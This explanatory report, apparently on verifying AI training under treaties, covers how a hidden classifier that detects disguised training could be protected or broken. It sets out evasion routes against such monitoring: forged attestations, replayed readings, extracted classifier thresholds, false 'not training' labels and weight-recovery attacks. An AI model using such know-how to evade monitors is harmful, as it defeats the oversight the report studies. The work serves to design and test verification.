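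Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one, and that it had never intended the algorithm to be secret. 9to5Mac, an Apple news site, pointed out that outsiders still lacked the database, which they would need to make a harmless picture trigger a match. Apple also planned to check matches on its own servers with a second, unpublished algorithm. The design therefore didn't rely on hiding the program that ran on the phone.

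Access to NeuralHash's internals made precise attacks possible, but users could evade some matches without it. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) used the network's internals to calculate slight image changes that forced or prevented a match. They also prevented matches with standard image edits. In *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, Schneier (2021) reported early tests in which images still matched after resizing and compression, but not after cropping or rotation. A user could have discovered this by guessing. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, after objections mainly about privacy.

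Cylance sold an antivirus product that used machine learning to score files on the customer's computer. In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber who had studied the product reported that it strongly favoured files containing text from a certain video game. Adding this text made most of the malicious programs they tried appear safe. Cylance denied that the method worked on everything and announced a fix within days. The product had been on sale for years by then, and outsiders cannot tell whether criminals had already found the weakness.

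Makers of anti-cheat software have the most experience with opponents who adapt every week. Their software runs on players' computers and looks for cheats, such as programs that aim automatically. They often use heavy obfuscation, send new detection code while people are playing, and delay bans so that cheat sellers can't tell how their customers were detected. In 2014, Gabe Newell, the head of the game company Valve, wrote that one check had led to bans for 570 cheaters and had worked for 13 days before cheat sellers found a way around it. He called that lifespan fairly typical.

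### An arms-control proposal to hide the host's code

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed the reverse for arms control, using obfuscation to hide the host's code from inspectors. The paper considers agreements that would, for instance, forbid AI from deciding when a military drone fires. After an inspection, the inspectors would keep an obfuscated copy of the drone's software. On later visits, they would compare it with the software in use, and any difference would show that somebody had changed the program.

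A cryptographic hash of the code would reveal such changes too, and Mittelsteadt thinks it would probably be more secure. Inspectors could run obfuscated code to learn what the system does, and they might find flaws in it to exploit. The paper also cites a web page, consulted in 2019, on which DARPA, the US military's research agency, estimated that the best available obfuscation techniques took only about a day of effort to break. The estimate is rough, but it is supported by the 2017 contest, in which most entries lasted less than a day.

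SafeWare was a DARPA programme to develop obfuscation with provable security. Mittelsteadt called it a moonshot. It helped fund research on indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), including work by Sahai, but it doesn't seem to have produced an obfuscator that is practical for ordinary programs.

One day of protection would do little for a drone's software, which may stay sensitive for as long as the drone is in service. A classifier's logic matters much less once the verifier has replaced the classifier. Weak obfuscation is therefore better suited to hiding a classifier from the host than to hiding a weapon's software from inspectors.

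### Can a verifier stay ahead with updates?

Companies that use white-box cryptography expect attackers to succeed eventually. Treff (2019) writes in *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates* that "secure" in the industry roughly means that nobody breaks the program within a certain number of days, and that the company should replace the program before somebody does. Alpírez Bock and Treff add that the replacement should follow a different design. Mittelsteadt notes that the US Defense Department describes the aim of its anti-tamper technology in similar terms.

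Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said that effective arms control verification detects a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator the benefit of it. By that standard, the classifier only has to stay secret long enough to prevent the host from finishing a significant disguised training run.

Suppose the verifier replaces the classifier every 30 days and the host trains only after reading the current version. If reading takes one day, as in DARPA's estimate, a run that needs 90 days of training takes 94 days. If reading takes ten days, the host has 20 days a month for training, and the run takes 140 days. If reading takes 28 days, the survival time of the best program in 2017, the run takes nearly four years. A LoRA job of a few hours would still fit into the time left after reading in all three cases, so updates can't stop small jobs. They could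 stop a large run if the obfuscation holds for most of each cycle.

The verifier also has to know how long the obfuscation holds. Game companies can buy the cheats that defeat their protections, and contest attackers claim points as soon as they find a key, but a host that has read the classifier has strong reason to stay silent. The verifier could hire its own attackers, but a better-equipped host might break the obfuscation in five days if they need 20. A game company can tolerate some undetected cheating in the meantime, but a treaty partner may not be able to accept one large hidden training run.

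Hosts may also insist on examining each update before it runs on their machines. If the host receives the obfuscated program 30 days in advance and the protection lasts 28 days, the host can read the classifier before it is first used. A shorter review would help keep the classifier secret but give the host less time to check that the program doesn't steal anything.

An update also has to change more than the obfuscation, because obfuscating the same forest again doesn't help the verifier once the host has read it. Even retraining may not be enough, as Rahman and Tajdari's LoRA results showed.

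The verifier can make updates more effective by applying each new classifier to old readings as well. A disguise would then have to pass next month's classifier, which the host can't have studied yet. At one byte per signal, 10,000 chips produce about 7.8 gigabytes of readings a day, so storage would be cheap. The readings could stay in the host's building if the verifier held commitments that prevented the host from altering them.

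## Can secure hardware hide the classifier from the hardware's owner?

Secure hardware can hide a classifier from anyone who controls only the software on a machine, including its administrator, but not reliably from an owner who can open the server. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secrets from current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, and both companies replied that they don't claim their products can withstand such attacks. A verifier could still place secure hardware in the host's building, but it would also have to guard the machine.

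The usual way to hide the classifier is to run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that keeps code and data secret from the machine's operating system and administrator. The host stores only an encrypted copy of the classifier, and the key exists only in the verifier's office and inside the processor. If the host received an obfuscated program instead, it would have the whole program and could study it indefinitely.

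### How the classifier would reach the chip

Suppose the verifier wants to run the 400-tree forest from the running example on a server in the host's building. The processor's maker has put a secret signing key inside it and issued a certificate for the matching public key. The host starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, inside the TEE. At first the virtual machine contains only a loader, a small program that holds no secrets and that the host may read.

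The processor hashes the loader and signs the hash together with a random number the verifier has just sent and a new public key the loader has generated. This signed statement about which software the hardware is running is called a remote attestation. The random number stops the host from reusing an old statement. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, compares the hash with the one it expects, and checks that the processor's firmware is up to date. It then encrypts the classifier's decryption key with the loader's public key and sends the encrypted key to the loader.

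The loader decrypts the classifier into memory that the processor encrypts with its own key, so the forest's thresholds are readable only inside the processor. The forest then labels each window of readings. The loader signs each label so the host can't alter it, and encrypts it so the host can't learn from it.

Each step relies on something the verifier can't check for itself:

| Step | What the verifier has to trust | What the host could do if that trust is misplaced |
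|---|---|---|
| Making the chip | The maker certifies only keys inside genuine processors and keeps no usable copies | Imitate a TEE with ordinary software |
| Attestation | The processor's firmware is sound and its signing key stays secret | Obtain the decryption key and read the classifier |
| Key release | The loader has no flaw that leaks the key | Decrypt the stored copy of the classifier |
| Running the forest | Memory encryption keeps the host out | Read the thresholds or change a result |
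| Sending the label | The label-signing key never leaves the TEE | Sign "not training" itself |

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE for servers, lists AMD first among the trusted parties. A regulator that supervises a company may accept having to trust AMD, but this is harder for rival states. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese verifier might fear that the United States could make one of them certify a false attestation for an American host, and a Chinese host might fear a back door. The primer also notes that the TEE protects the environment in which a program runs, not the program itself. A classifier with a programming error could therefore still leak its thresholds.

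### What current chips offer, and at what cost

Intel sells two kinds of TEE. The older, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects a single program, while Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, as AMD's SEV-SNP does. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU starts in a confidential state and encrypts its links to the main processor and to other GPUs. The customer checks one attestation for the processor and another for the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only if the whole chain of certificates is valid.

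The GPU's own memory is less well protected. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, hardware controls which code may read this memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, because encryption would slow every access. It is therefore safer to run a classifier on the main processor, whose memory is at least encrypted.

Confidential mode slows computation only slightly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that it slowed most typical language-model queries on an Nvidia H100 by less than 7%, and the largest models hardly at all. Most of the slowdown came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models inside Intel's TEEs and found that throughput fell by less than 10%. The classifier does so little computing that the overhead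 of protecting it is negligible. The overhead matters only if the host's own workloads must also run in confidential mode, for example so that the GPUs can attest to their firmware. A 5% loss across 10,000 chips would equal the work of 500 chips.

Companies already use this technology to run proprietary models on machines they don't own. In April 2025, Google and Nvidia announced that customers would be able to run Google's Gemini models in their own data centres, on Nvidia Blackwell servers with confidential computing. The hardware is meant to hide the weights from the customer and the customer's prompts from outsiders. Google is in much the same technical position as a verifier, but it can choose its customers and sue any that break the contract, whereas a verifier has to deal with the host it most suspects.

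### The physical attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 defeated these protections. All of them required hands-on access to the server's memory modules.

| Attack | Protection defeated | Equipment cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Protected memory, which attackers could read and alter on Intel SGX |
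| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The key that signs a machine's attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes as possible attackers and warns that the attack may leave no trace. SecurityWeek reports that the same team broke AMD's protection a year earlier with BadRAM, an attack that used $10 worth of equipment. Intel and AMD fixed that weakness with software updates, but the new one is in the hardware.

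Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the WireTap attack, which extracted an attestation key in 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The researchers then used such keys to decrypt private data on two blockchain networks and fake proofs of storage on a third.

In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues, largely the same group, extended the attack to the newest servers. They note that earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tools a hobbyist would own. The Intel machine they attacked was fully updated and had the highest trust status, so a verifier that checked its firmware would have found nothing wrong. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run unprotected GPU workloads that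 appeared to be protected. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attack takes three minutes and that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, as a host does on its own machines.

No further physical attack of this kind seems to have appeared as of autumn 2026, but the existing ones still work. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how current processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for coping with these attacks, calls it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

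Neither Intel nor AMD accepts that its product failed. In response to the first two attacks, Intel said its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It therefore didn't plan to list the attacks in the public vulnerability catalogue, but said an optional integrity mode on newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) ruled out a fix because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks.

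The weakness is partly a result of protecting more memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that an earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, encrypted memory more strongly but could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version protects up to a terabyte. A forest with 80,000 tests needs only about 1.3 megabytes if each test takes 16 bytes, so it would have fitted easily in the memory the older version protected. Intel has since dropped SGX from its new desktop and laptop processors, but the older version suggests that a small classifier is easier to protect than a whole virtual machine or a large model.

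### Why the exclusion matters when the host owns the building

*AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the company that runs the software usually also houses the machines. The TEE's design assumes that this company may try to spy on its customers through software but won't open the servers. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary customer, since a large cloud company has locked buildings, staff rules and a reputation to lose. In verification, however, the company that controls access to the servers is itself under suspicion, so the verifier can't assume it won't open them.

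The usual responses to the 2025 attacks don't help here, because they all rely on the reputation of whoever houses the machine. Chuang and colleagues report that blockchain projects have begun to check whether a processor is in a secure cloud data centre. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its machines, and Intel suggests that owners show which processors are theirs. But here the host is the suspect, so even if it could truthfully prove that a server is in its own well-guarded data centre, the verifier would learn only that the suspect has the server.

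A stolen attestation key is especially damaging because it works on other machines. With an extracted Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false attestations on any processor. A host could therefore attack one server in a private laboratory and leave every machine in the monitored data centre untouched. It could then send the verifier a forged attestation, receive the decryption key, and read the classifier in ordinary memory, which would destroy logic secrecy. The host could also sign labels reporting "not training" whatever its chips were doing, which would destroy integrity as well.

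Unlike with obfuscated software, frequent updates don't limit this damage, because a stolen key opens every later release until someone notices the theft and revokes the key. The verifier could also obfuscate the classifier inside the TEE, so that the host would still have to reverse-engineer each release. Garbled circuits avoid the problem because they never reveal the thresholds to the host.

Software attacks are a further risk. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, list several that broke Intel's and AMD's TEEs, and conclude that TEE designers have repeatedly underestimated attackers.

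One of Chuang and colleagues' suggestions, releasing secrets only to particular processors known to be in safe places, does suit a verifier. A key stolen from any other processor would then be useless. But the verifier would have to secure those places itself, inside the host's building.

### Guarding one machine instead of thousands

The classifier could run on a single machine that the verifier supplies, with a second as a spare, so the verifier doesn't need to guard every server. One ordinary processor is enough for 10,000 chips. At 3,000 comparisons per window, labelling their windows takes about a million comparisons a second, and computing the features adds perhaps a few tens of millions of operations.

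A separate machine has other advantages over a TEE in the host's servers. The verifier can choose a processor that keeps the whole forest in on-chip memory, where attacks on memory modules can't reach it. The host also can't easily buy identical machines to practise attacks on. Petrie and Aarne's proposed guarantee processor is similar, although they want its design to be open. The parts for a verifier's machine exist, but nobody seems to have built and tested the whole system for AI verification. The host would also need some assurance about what a sealed machine on its premises does.

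Tamper-responding enclosures are the most mature protection for such a machine. They surround the electronics with sensors and erase the secret keys if somebody opens the case, drills into it, or pushes its temperature or voltage out of range. Banks have used them for decades in hardware security modules, which are small computers that store keys. In 1998, an IBM module became the first device to reach the highest level of the US government's FIPS 140 standard for such equipment. The enclosures work best for devices the size of an expansion card. A rack of AI chips needs far more cooling and cabling, and every opening for air or wires gives an attacker a way in.

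A certificate doesn't guarantee that the enclosure will keep attackers out. In 2008, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson showed that two popular models of card-payment terminal, both certified as tamper-resistant, failed to protect customers' card details and PINs. A state would have far more skill and money than a card thief. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report based on a workshop with hardware-security researchers, lists protection against attackers that capable among the problems that still need research.

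Seals are cheaper. A seal should show afterwards that somebody opened a case, though it doesn't stop them from opening it. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used seals and cameras at nuclear sites. But in the 1990s, Roger Johnston and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied 94 kinds of seal, many of them used for important purposes, and found quick, inexpensive ways to defeat every one. They thought small changes to the seals, or to how people used them, could often improve them greatly.

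Inspectors can check the seals, compare the machine with photographs of its interior, or take it away for examination. Nuclear inspectors have established procedures for this, but there don't seem to be any for AI data centres. Occasional visits are also unlikely to catch an attack that takes minutes and leaves no trace, so they need to be combined with seals or continuous camera surveillance.

For a classifier, detecting a break-in is almost as good as preventing it. If a seal is broken, the verifier can install a new version, run it on the stored readings, and ask the host for an explanation. This works only if the verifier learns of the break-in soon enough and the same disguises don't also fool the new version. If the enclosure erases its key when disturbed, the host could trigger the erasure deliberately, blame an earthquake or a clumsy technician, and train while the monitor is out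 of service. The agreement would need a rule for these gaps, such as stopping the chips until a replacement arrives.

### Genuine readings for a hidden classifier

Hiding the classifier in secure hardware doesn't stop the host from replaying old readings, recorded during real inference, while its chips are training a model. Ensuring that the readings are genuine is therefore more useful than keeping the classifier secret.

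Rahman and Tajdari set out three guarantees that the hardware has to provide before their results apply to a host that owns the machines:

- **A protected read path.** The monitoring program has to take each value from a place where the host can't change it, such as a protected part of the GPU's firmware.
- **Signed telemetry.** The GPU has to sign its readings with a key built into the hardware. Each signed message must include a fresh random number from the verifier, so that an old recording won't pass as new.
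- **Secure boot.** At start-up, each piece of software has to check the next one before running it. An attestation must then cover the monitoring program, its feature calculations and the classifier, so that the host can't replace any of them.

A TEE in the main processor, or a sealed machine from the verifier, can supply only the third. The first two depend on the GPU or a separate sensor, and according to Monfared and colleagues, current GPUs don't supply them. A host with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress the built-in counters, and even an H100 has no tamper-proof log of how its owner uses it. Confidential mode protects the data in a workload, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate record of how much work the chip did.

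Signed readings must also come from the right chip, as Chuang and colleagues' borrowed Nvidia attestation shows. If the verifier accepts signatures from any genuine GPU, the host could train on one chip and send readings from another that really is running inference. The verifier needs a list of the monitored chips' keys and some way to confirm that each key is still attached to its own chip.

A signature proves only which sensor produced a reading. The building's owner controls the sensor's surroundings, including the cooling and the power supply, and may be able to make a working sensor measure the wrong thing. Gargiulo and Kulp prefer a current probe that belongs to the verifier. This removes the need to trust the GPU's counters, but the verifier then has to ensure that all of the chip's power passes through the probe. Seals and inspection may be more useful around the sensors than around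 the classifier.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that their work turns detecting training into a hardware-security problem, which is whether anyone can build the hardware this requires. The machine that runs the classifier is the easier part, because the verifier needs only one, while trustworthy readings have to come from every chip.

### Signals that need no trusted hardware

Monfared and colleagues try to verify what a GPU is doing without trusted hardware, even if both the host's computer and the GPU may report false information. The verifier sends the GPU a task and times the answer instead of reading counters. A GPU that is busy with other work will return the answer late, and the host can't speed up the chip to hide the delay.

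They tested four kinds of task. In the first, the GPU tries inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a target value. The verifier can check the winning input with a single calculation, but the search depends on luck, so judging how busy the chip is takes many rounds. The second is a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result. Its timing is much more regular. The third consists of large matrix multiplications, which use the same specialised circuits as nearly all the work of large AI models.

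The fourth task tests memory. The verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data, which can't be compressed. At unpredictable moments, on average once a minute in the experiments, it sends a new random number, which the GPU must combine with the data in a calculation that reads from scattered places in memory. If the host has moved the data elsewhere to make room for another job, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of test data, fetching added more than 350 milliseconds to the response time, and responses with and without this delay were easy to tell apart.

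Answers to the other tasks also came later when the researchers ran hidden language models on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays. A model with 72 billion parameters was too big to fit in the GPU's memory beside the 60 gigabytes of test data. It pushed part of the data out, and the response time revealed this.

None of these tests needs a secret classifier. The host can know exactly how they work, because the verifier hides only the next random number and when it will arrive. The tests therefore fit Kerckhoffs's principle much better than a hidden forest does.

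These tasks take resources from the host. The first three run continuously, use extra power, and slow the host's permitted work. The memory test uses little power and hardly slows other work, but it takes up 60 gigabytes, three-quarters of the memory on a standard H100. The host could also have another GPU of the same model answer the first three tasks, because the numerical fingerprint that Monfared and colleagues propose identifies the GPU model, not the individual chip. To prevent this, the verifier would have to know how many chips the host has and test them all at once.

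The evidence is preliminary. Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for raising an alarm and report no rates of missed or false alarms. They describe the measurements as indicators, not proof, and didn't test a host that was trying to disguise training. The timings show how busy or full a GPU is, but not whether it is doing training or inference. In the running example, where inference is allowed, a late answer could mean that many users are online. The method would be better suited to a rule that certain chips must stay idle.

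The memory test might still restrict training indirectly. A common way of training all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a model with seven billion parameters. Running the same model takes about 14 gigabytes. If the verifier's data left 20 gigabytes free on each chip, one chip could run the model, but training it this way would take at least six, and the traffic between them might reveal the training. Training with LoRA, which keeps most of the weights fixed, could still fit on one chip.

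## How are model weights disguised on untrusted machines, and how far does the analogy hold?

A company that puts a valuable model on someone else's device often can't fit the whole model into the device's protected hardware. Researchers have therefore proposed disguising the weights so that an ordinary GPU can compute with them without revealing them. In tests of the disguises that take the least computation, attackers have copied models almost as well as if the weights had been undisguised. A verification classifier is small enough to fit in the protected hardware, so it needs no such disguise. In other ways it is harder to protect than a model, mainly because the verifier is unlikely to notice a theft.

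### Why large models are split

On phones and laptops, a trusted execution environment (TEE) has little protected memory and can't use the GPU. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected GPU, but is eight to nine times faster than running the whole model inside a TEE. This implies that a TEE alone is roughly 20 to 40 times slower than the GPU. Nvidia's confidential computing mode avoids the problem in data centres, but consumer devices generally lack it.

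Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying inputs by matrices of weights. Usually, the TEE disguises each weight matrix and passes it to the GPU, which multiplies the input by the disguised matrix. The TEE then recovers the correct result from the GPU's output. It also performs the lighter steps between multiplications.

Suppose one layer has these secret weights *W* and receives the input *x*:

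```
W = | 2  1 |        x = | 1  2 |
    | 0  3 |
```

The correct result is *xW* = (1·2 + 2·0, 1·1 + 2·3) = (2, 7). To hide *W*, the TEE multiplies the first column by 5 and the second by 2, then swaps them:

```
| 2  1 |   scale   | 10  2 |   swap   | 2  10 |
| 0  3 |   ---->   |  0  6 |   --->   | 6   0 |
```

The GPU receives only the last matrix and computes (1·2 + 2·6, 1·10 + 2·0) = (14, 10). The TEE swaps the two numbers back to get (10, 14), then divides them by 5 and 2 respectively to recover (2, 7).

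The TEE avoids more computation as the matrix grows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the GPU performs about 16.8 million multiplications per input row, while the TEE only reorders and divides 4,096 numbers.

### How a public model gives the disguise away

The GPU's owner sees the columns (2, 6) and (10, 0) and doesn't know their original order or scale. But developers often make a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which changes the weights only slightly. Suppose the matching columns of the public model are (2.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 3.1).

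Scaling a column changes its length but not its direction. The column (10, 0) points almost the same way as (2.1, 0.1), and (2, 6) almost the same way as (0.9, 3.1), so the attacker can match the columns by direction and undo the swap. Shrinking each column to the length of its public counterpart gives (2.10, 0) and (1.02, 3.06). The secret columns were (2, 0) and (1, 3), so every recovered weight is within about 5% of the original.

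The 2025 paper *Game of Arrows* used this idea in an attack named ArrowMatch. The attack works against schemes that shuffle and rescale columns, according to *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026). After matching the columns, the attacker fine-tunes the recovered model on a small amount of data to correct the remaining errors. *Game of Arrows* also proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which adds a mask to the weights before shuffling them.

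### What the defences hide, and from whom

The defences differ in whom they guard against as well as in cost:

| Scheme | What it disguises | Whom it guards against | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowCloak | Weight matrices | The device's owner | About 1.5 times the latency of TSQP, an earlier scheme |
| Amulet | All the weights | The device's owner | 2.8–4.8 times the latency of an unprotected GPU |
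| MirageNet | Weights of small image-recognition models | The device's owner | About 29% less throughput than its TEE–GPU baseline |
| CloakLM | The layout of the weights in GPU memory | Other customers, other GPUs and eavesdroppers on the data links | No measurable slowdown |

CloakLM would not help a verifier, because it doesn't protect the weights from whoever controls the software that serves the model. It scatters the weights across GPU memory so that a thief who copies the raw memory can't tell which piece belongs where. *CloakLM* reports that an attacker could reassemble 11 gigabytes of an unprotected language model in about eight hours, but that the same method failed to reassemble even a 64-megabyte protected model in that time. The serving software must track where each piece is, however, so a host that controls the software can look up the locations. The stated goal is to make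 theft harder, not to keep the weights secret from everyone.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) does treat the device's owner as the attacker. It disguises kernels, the small blocks of weights that an image-recognition model slides across a picture, by subtracting a secret mixture of random kernels from each real one, adding decoys, and shuffling the order. The TEE stores a record of these changes and uses it to correct the GPU's results.

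In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a thief who started from the disguised weights produced a copy only 0.56 times as accurate as one made from the model's answers alone. This doesn't make MirageNet safer than a black box, because a thief can ignore the disguised weights and use the answers. The published algorithm also seems to have a simple flaw. It subtracts the same mixture from every kernel in a layer, so subtracting one disguised kernel from another cancels the mixture and leaves the true difference between the originals. The preprint doesn't report a test of this. It is evidently a draft, since its abstract still contains a reminder to replace the main efficiency figure with the real one.

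Amulet is designed to remove the delay caused by passing data back and forth. In a prototype that Zhou and colleagues built, running one protected block of a small language model with ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds. Data transfers and the TEE's corrections took 850 milliseconds of that, while the GPU's calculations took about 6.

Amulet avoids most of this by letting the disguise of one layer cancel the disguise of the layer before. For two successive layers, the TEE chooses random matrices *Q*₀, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ and gives the GPU

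*Q*₀⁻¹*W*₁*Q*₁ and *Q*₁⁻¹*W*₂*Q*₂.

The first layer's output carries the factor *Q*₁, and the second layer's *Q*₁⁻¹ cancels it. The TEE only has to disguise the input and recover the final answer, however many layers there are. Each column of a disguised matrix is a mixture of all the original columns, so matching directions one by one no longer works.

Amulet's latency figures leave out the time needed to prepare fresh random masks for each run, which was about 0.7 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model. A phone that classifies an occasional message could prepare them while idle, but a chatbot would need new masks for every token it writes, because it runs its model once per token. The disguised models also take up more storage. ResNet-50, an image model, grew from 90 to 266 megabytes.

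### The 2026 attack on combined disguises

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues argued that no combination of the usual tricks can hide the directions of a matrix's columns. They examined seven published schemes and found that all of them use one or more of four operations:

- shuffling the columns, which they write as multiplying by a matrix Π;
- rescaling each column, which they write as multiplying by a matrix *D*;
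- adding a sparse mask *S*, which changes only a few of the entries;
- adding a low-rank mask *L*, whose columns are all mixtures of a few secret ones.

They proved that any affordable sequence of these operations, in any order, reduces to

(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π.

Stacking more of these operations only changes the values of *S*, *L*, *D* and Π. Shuffling the columns (Π) and rescaling them (*D*) leave each column's direction intact. A sparse mask (*S*) barely tilts a column, because most of its entries stay the same. A low-rank mask (*L*) can change a column a lot, but only along a few directions. In one setting, each column had 768 entries and the mask acted in only two dimensions, so an attacker who found those two could read the other 766 unmasked.

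Their attack, Collapse, needs at least four disguised versions of the same matrix. It gets them because the TEE changes the disguise every few rounds to stop attackers from studying one version for long. The attack first works out which columns correspond across versions. Two sets of columns together contain fewer independent directions when they come from the same originals, so counting these directions shows how far the sets overlap. The attack then compares the aligned versions to find and remove the low-rank masks. Finally, it matches the columns to a public model, replaces entries that look masked with public values, and fine-tunes the result on at most 1% of the original amount of training data.

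Zhou and colleagues tested five published schemes and the general formula on ten combinations of model and task. The table gives the average accuracy of the thief's copy.

| What the thief starts from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The disguised weights, used as they are | 40–41% |
| The public model, ignoring the disguised weights | 62.5% |
| The weights recovered by Collapse | 90.0–90.6% |
| The real weights | 91.1% |

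The first row shows how a weak defence can look strong. A designer who tests only direct use of the disguised weights would conclude that they are worse than useless to a thief.

The largest model in these tests had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and each accuracy result comes from a single run. The attack also depends on a public model related to the secret one. A developer that trained its model from scratch and never published anything similar would leave the attacker without that reference.

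Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to the amount of computation needed to undo a disguise. Adding a completely random matrix *R* to the weights would hide them well, but the TEE would then have to compute *xR* to correct the GPU's answer. That takes as much work as computing *xW*, so the TEE would save nothing by using the GPU. A disguise saves time only if it has a simple structure that the TEE can undo quickly, and the attacker exploits this structure.

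They also propose a new disguise that mixes both rows and columns. It has about the same overhead as ArrowCloak and reduced the thief's average accuracy to 62.2%, roughly what the public model gives. But they tested it only against the existing version of Collapse, which they had designed for older schemes. ArrowCloak lasted about a year before it was defeated by an attack designed for its type of disguise.

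### Does Amulet's proof survive?

Collapse doesn't break Amulet, which isn't among the seven schemes. Amulet's dense random matrices destroy the column directions that the attack needs. It can use such matrices because the TEE doesn't undo them after every layer. Mao and colleagues state theorems that the disguised model gives the device's owner no information about the weights, whatever computing power the owner has. The theorems assume a perfect TEE and don't cover what the owner can learn from the model's answers.

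There doesn't seem to be a published attack on Amulet, but two of its features appear to contradict the claim of zero information. One is its handling of ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The GPU performs this step, so it needs the correct sign of each number. Amulet shuffles the numbers and multiplies them by random positive factors, which leaves their signs unchanged. The machine's owner can therefore work out what share of the layer's true values is positive, although under one of the theorems the owner should learn nothing about those values.

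The other concerns attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. Two of its weight matrices, *W*ᵥ and *W*ₒ, appear in disguised form as *N*⁻¹*W*ᵥ*S* and *S*⁻¹*W*ₒ*N*, where *N* and *S* are secret. Multiplying them cancels *S*:

(*N*⁻¹*W*ᵥ*S*)(*S*⁻¹*W*ₒ*N*) = *N*⁻¹(*W*ᵥ*W*ₒ)*N*.

This product has the same eigenvalues as *W*ᵥ*W*ₒ and the same sum of diagonal entries, by a basic result of linear algebra, so the owner can calculate both exactly. Mao and colleagues prove their result for individual layers and argue that combining layers leaks nothing more, but this leak appears only when the owner combines two matrices.

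Neither leak reveals the weights. The second might help an attacker who has a public base model and could use approximate values of *W*ᵥ*W*ₒ to set up linear equations for *N*. Nobody seems to have tried this. Amulet may still be hard to break in practice, but the claim that it reveals nothing doesn't seem to hold for the published design.

### A model that runs only with permission

An OML ("open-access, monetizable and loyal") model is one that anyone can download but that works properly only with its owner's permission. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a user send the owner a short code derived from each input. If the owner approves, the owner sends back a digital permission valid only for that input. Without that permission, the model gives poor answers.

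The simplest version is a program that checks the permission and then runs the model. A user who can read the program would delete the check. The check therefore has to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it ruins the model.

Cheng and colleagues show that no scheme can resist an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions, because the attacker can train a copy on the permitted answers, so the owner has to ration permissions. In their analysis, the number of answers needed for a copy grows with the model's complexity, and halving the error the attacker will tolerate quadruples that number. They also argue that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would make OML possible, but their proof seems incomplete, because iO guarantees only that equivalent programs look alike once obfuscated. A method that removed the permission check from all of them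 wouldn't contradict that guarantee.

They recommend ordinary software obfuscation because it is cheap and easy to apply, but say it gives no guaranteed security. They write that against a dedicated team, it is "not the question of whether the obfuscation will be broken, but rather when". A TEE would offer stronger protection but require trust in the hardware. Homomorphic encryption would be 1,000 to 100,000 times slower than running the model normally.

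The version they built, OML 1.0, tries to catch unauthorised use afterwards rather than prevent it. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to secret questions, called fingerprints. Companies that offer the model to the public sign a licence, deposit money, and report each use. Inspectors pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the model gives the secret response and the company hasn't reported that use, the company loses its deposit. A company that hides 10% of its use would have a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of escaping detection over 50 such questions.

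A model with about seven billion parameters could hold roughly 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy. Typically, about half or more of them survived when somebody fine-tuned the model for another purpose. The fingerprints have to stay secret, because a company that knows them can filter out the questions that trigger them.

### Code, weights and classifier compared

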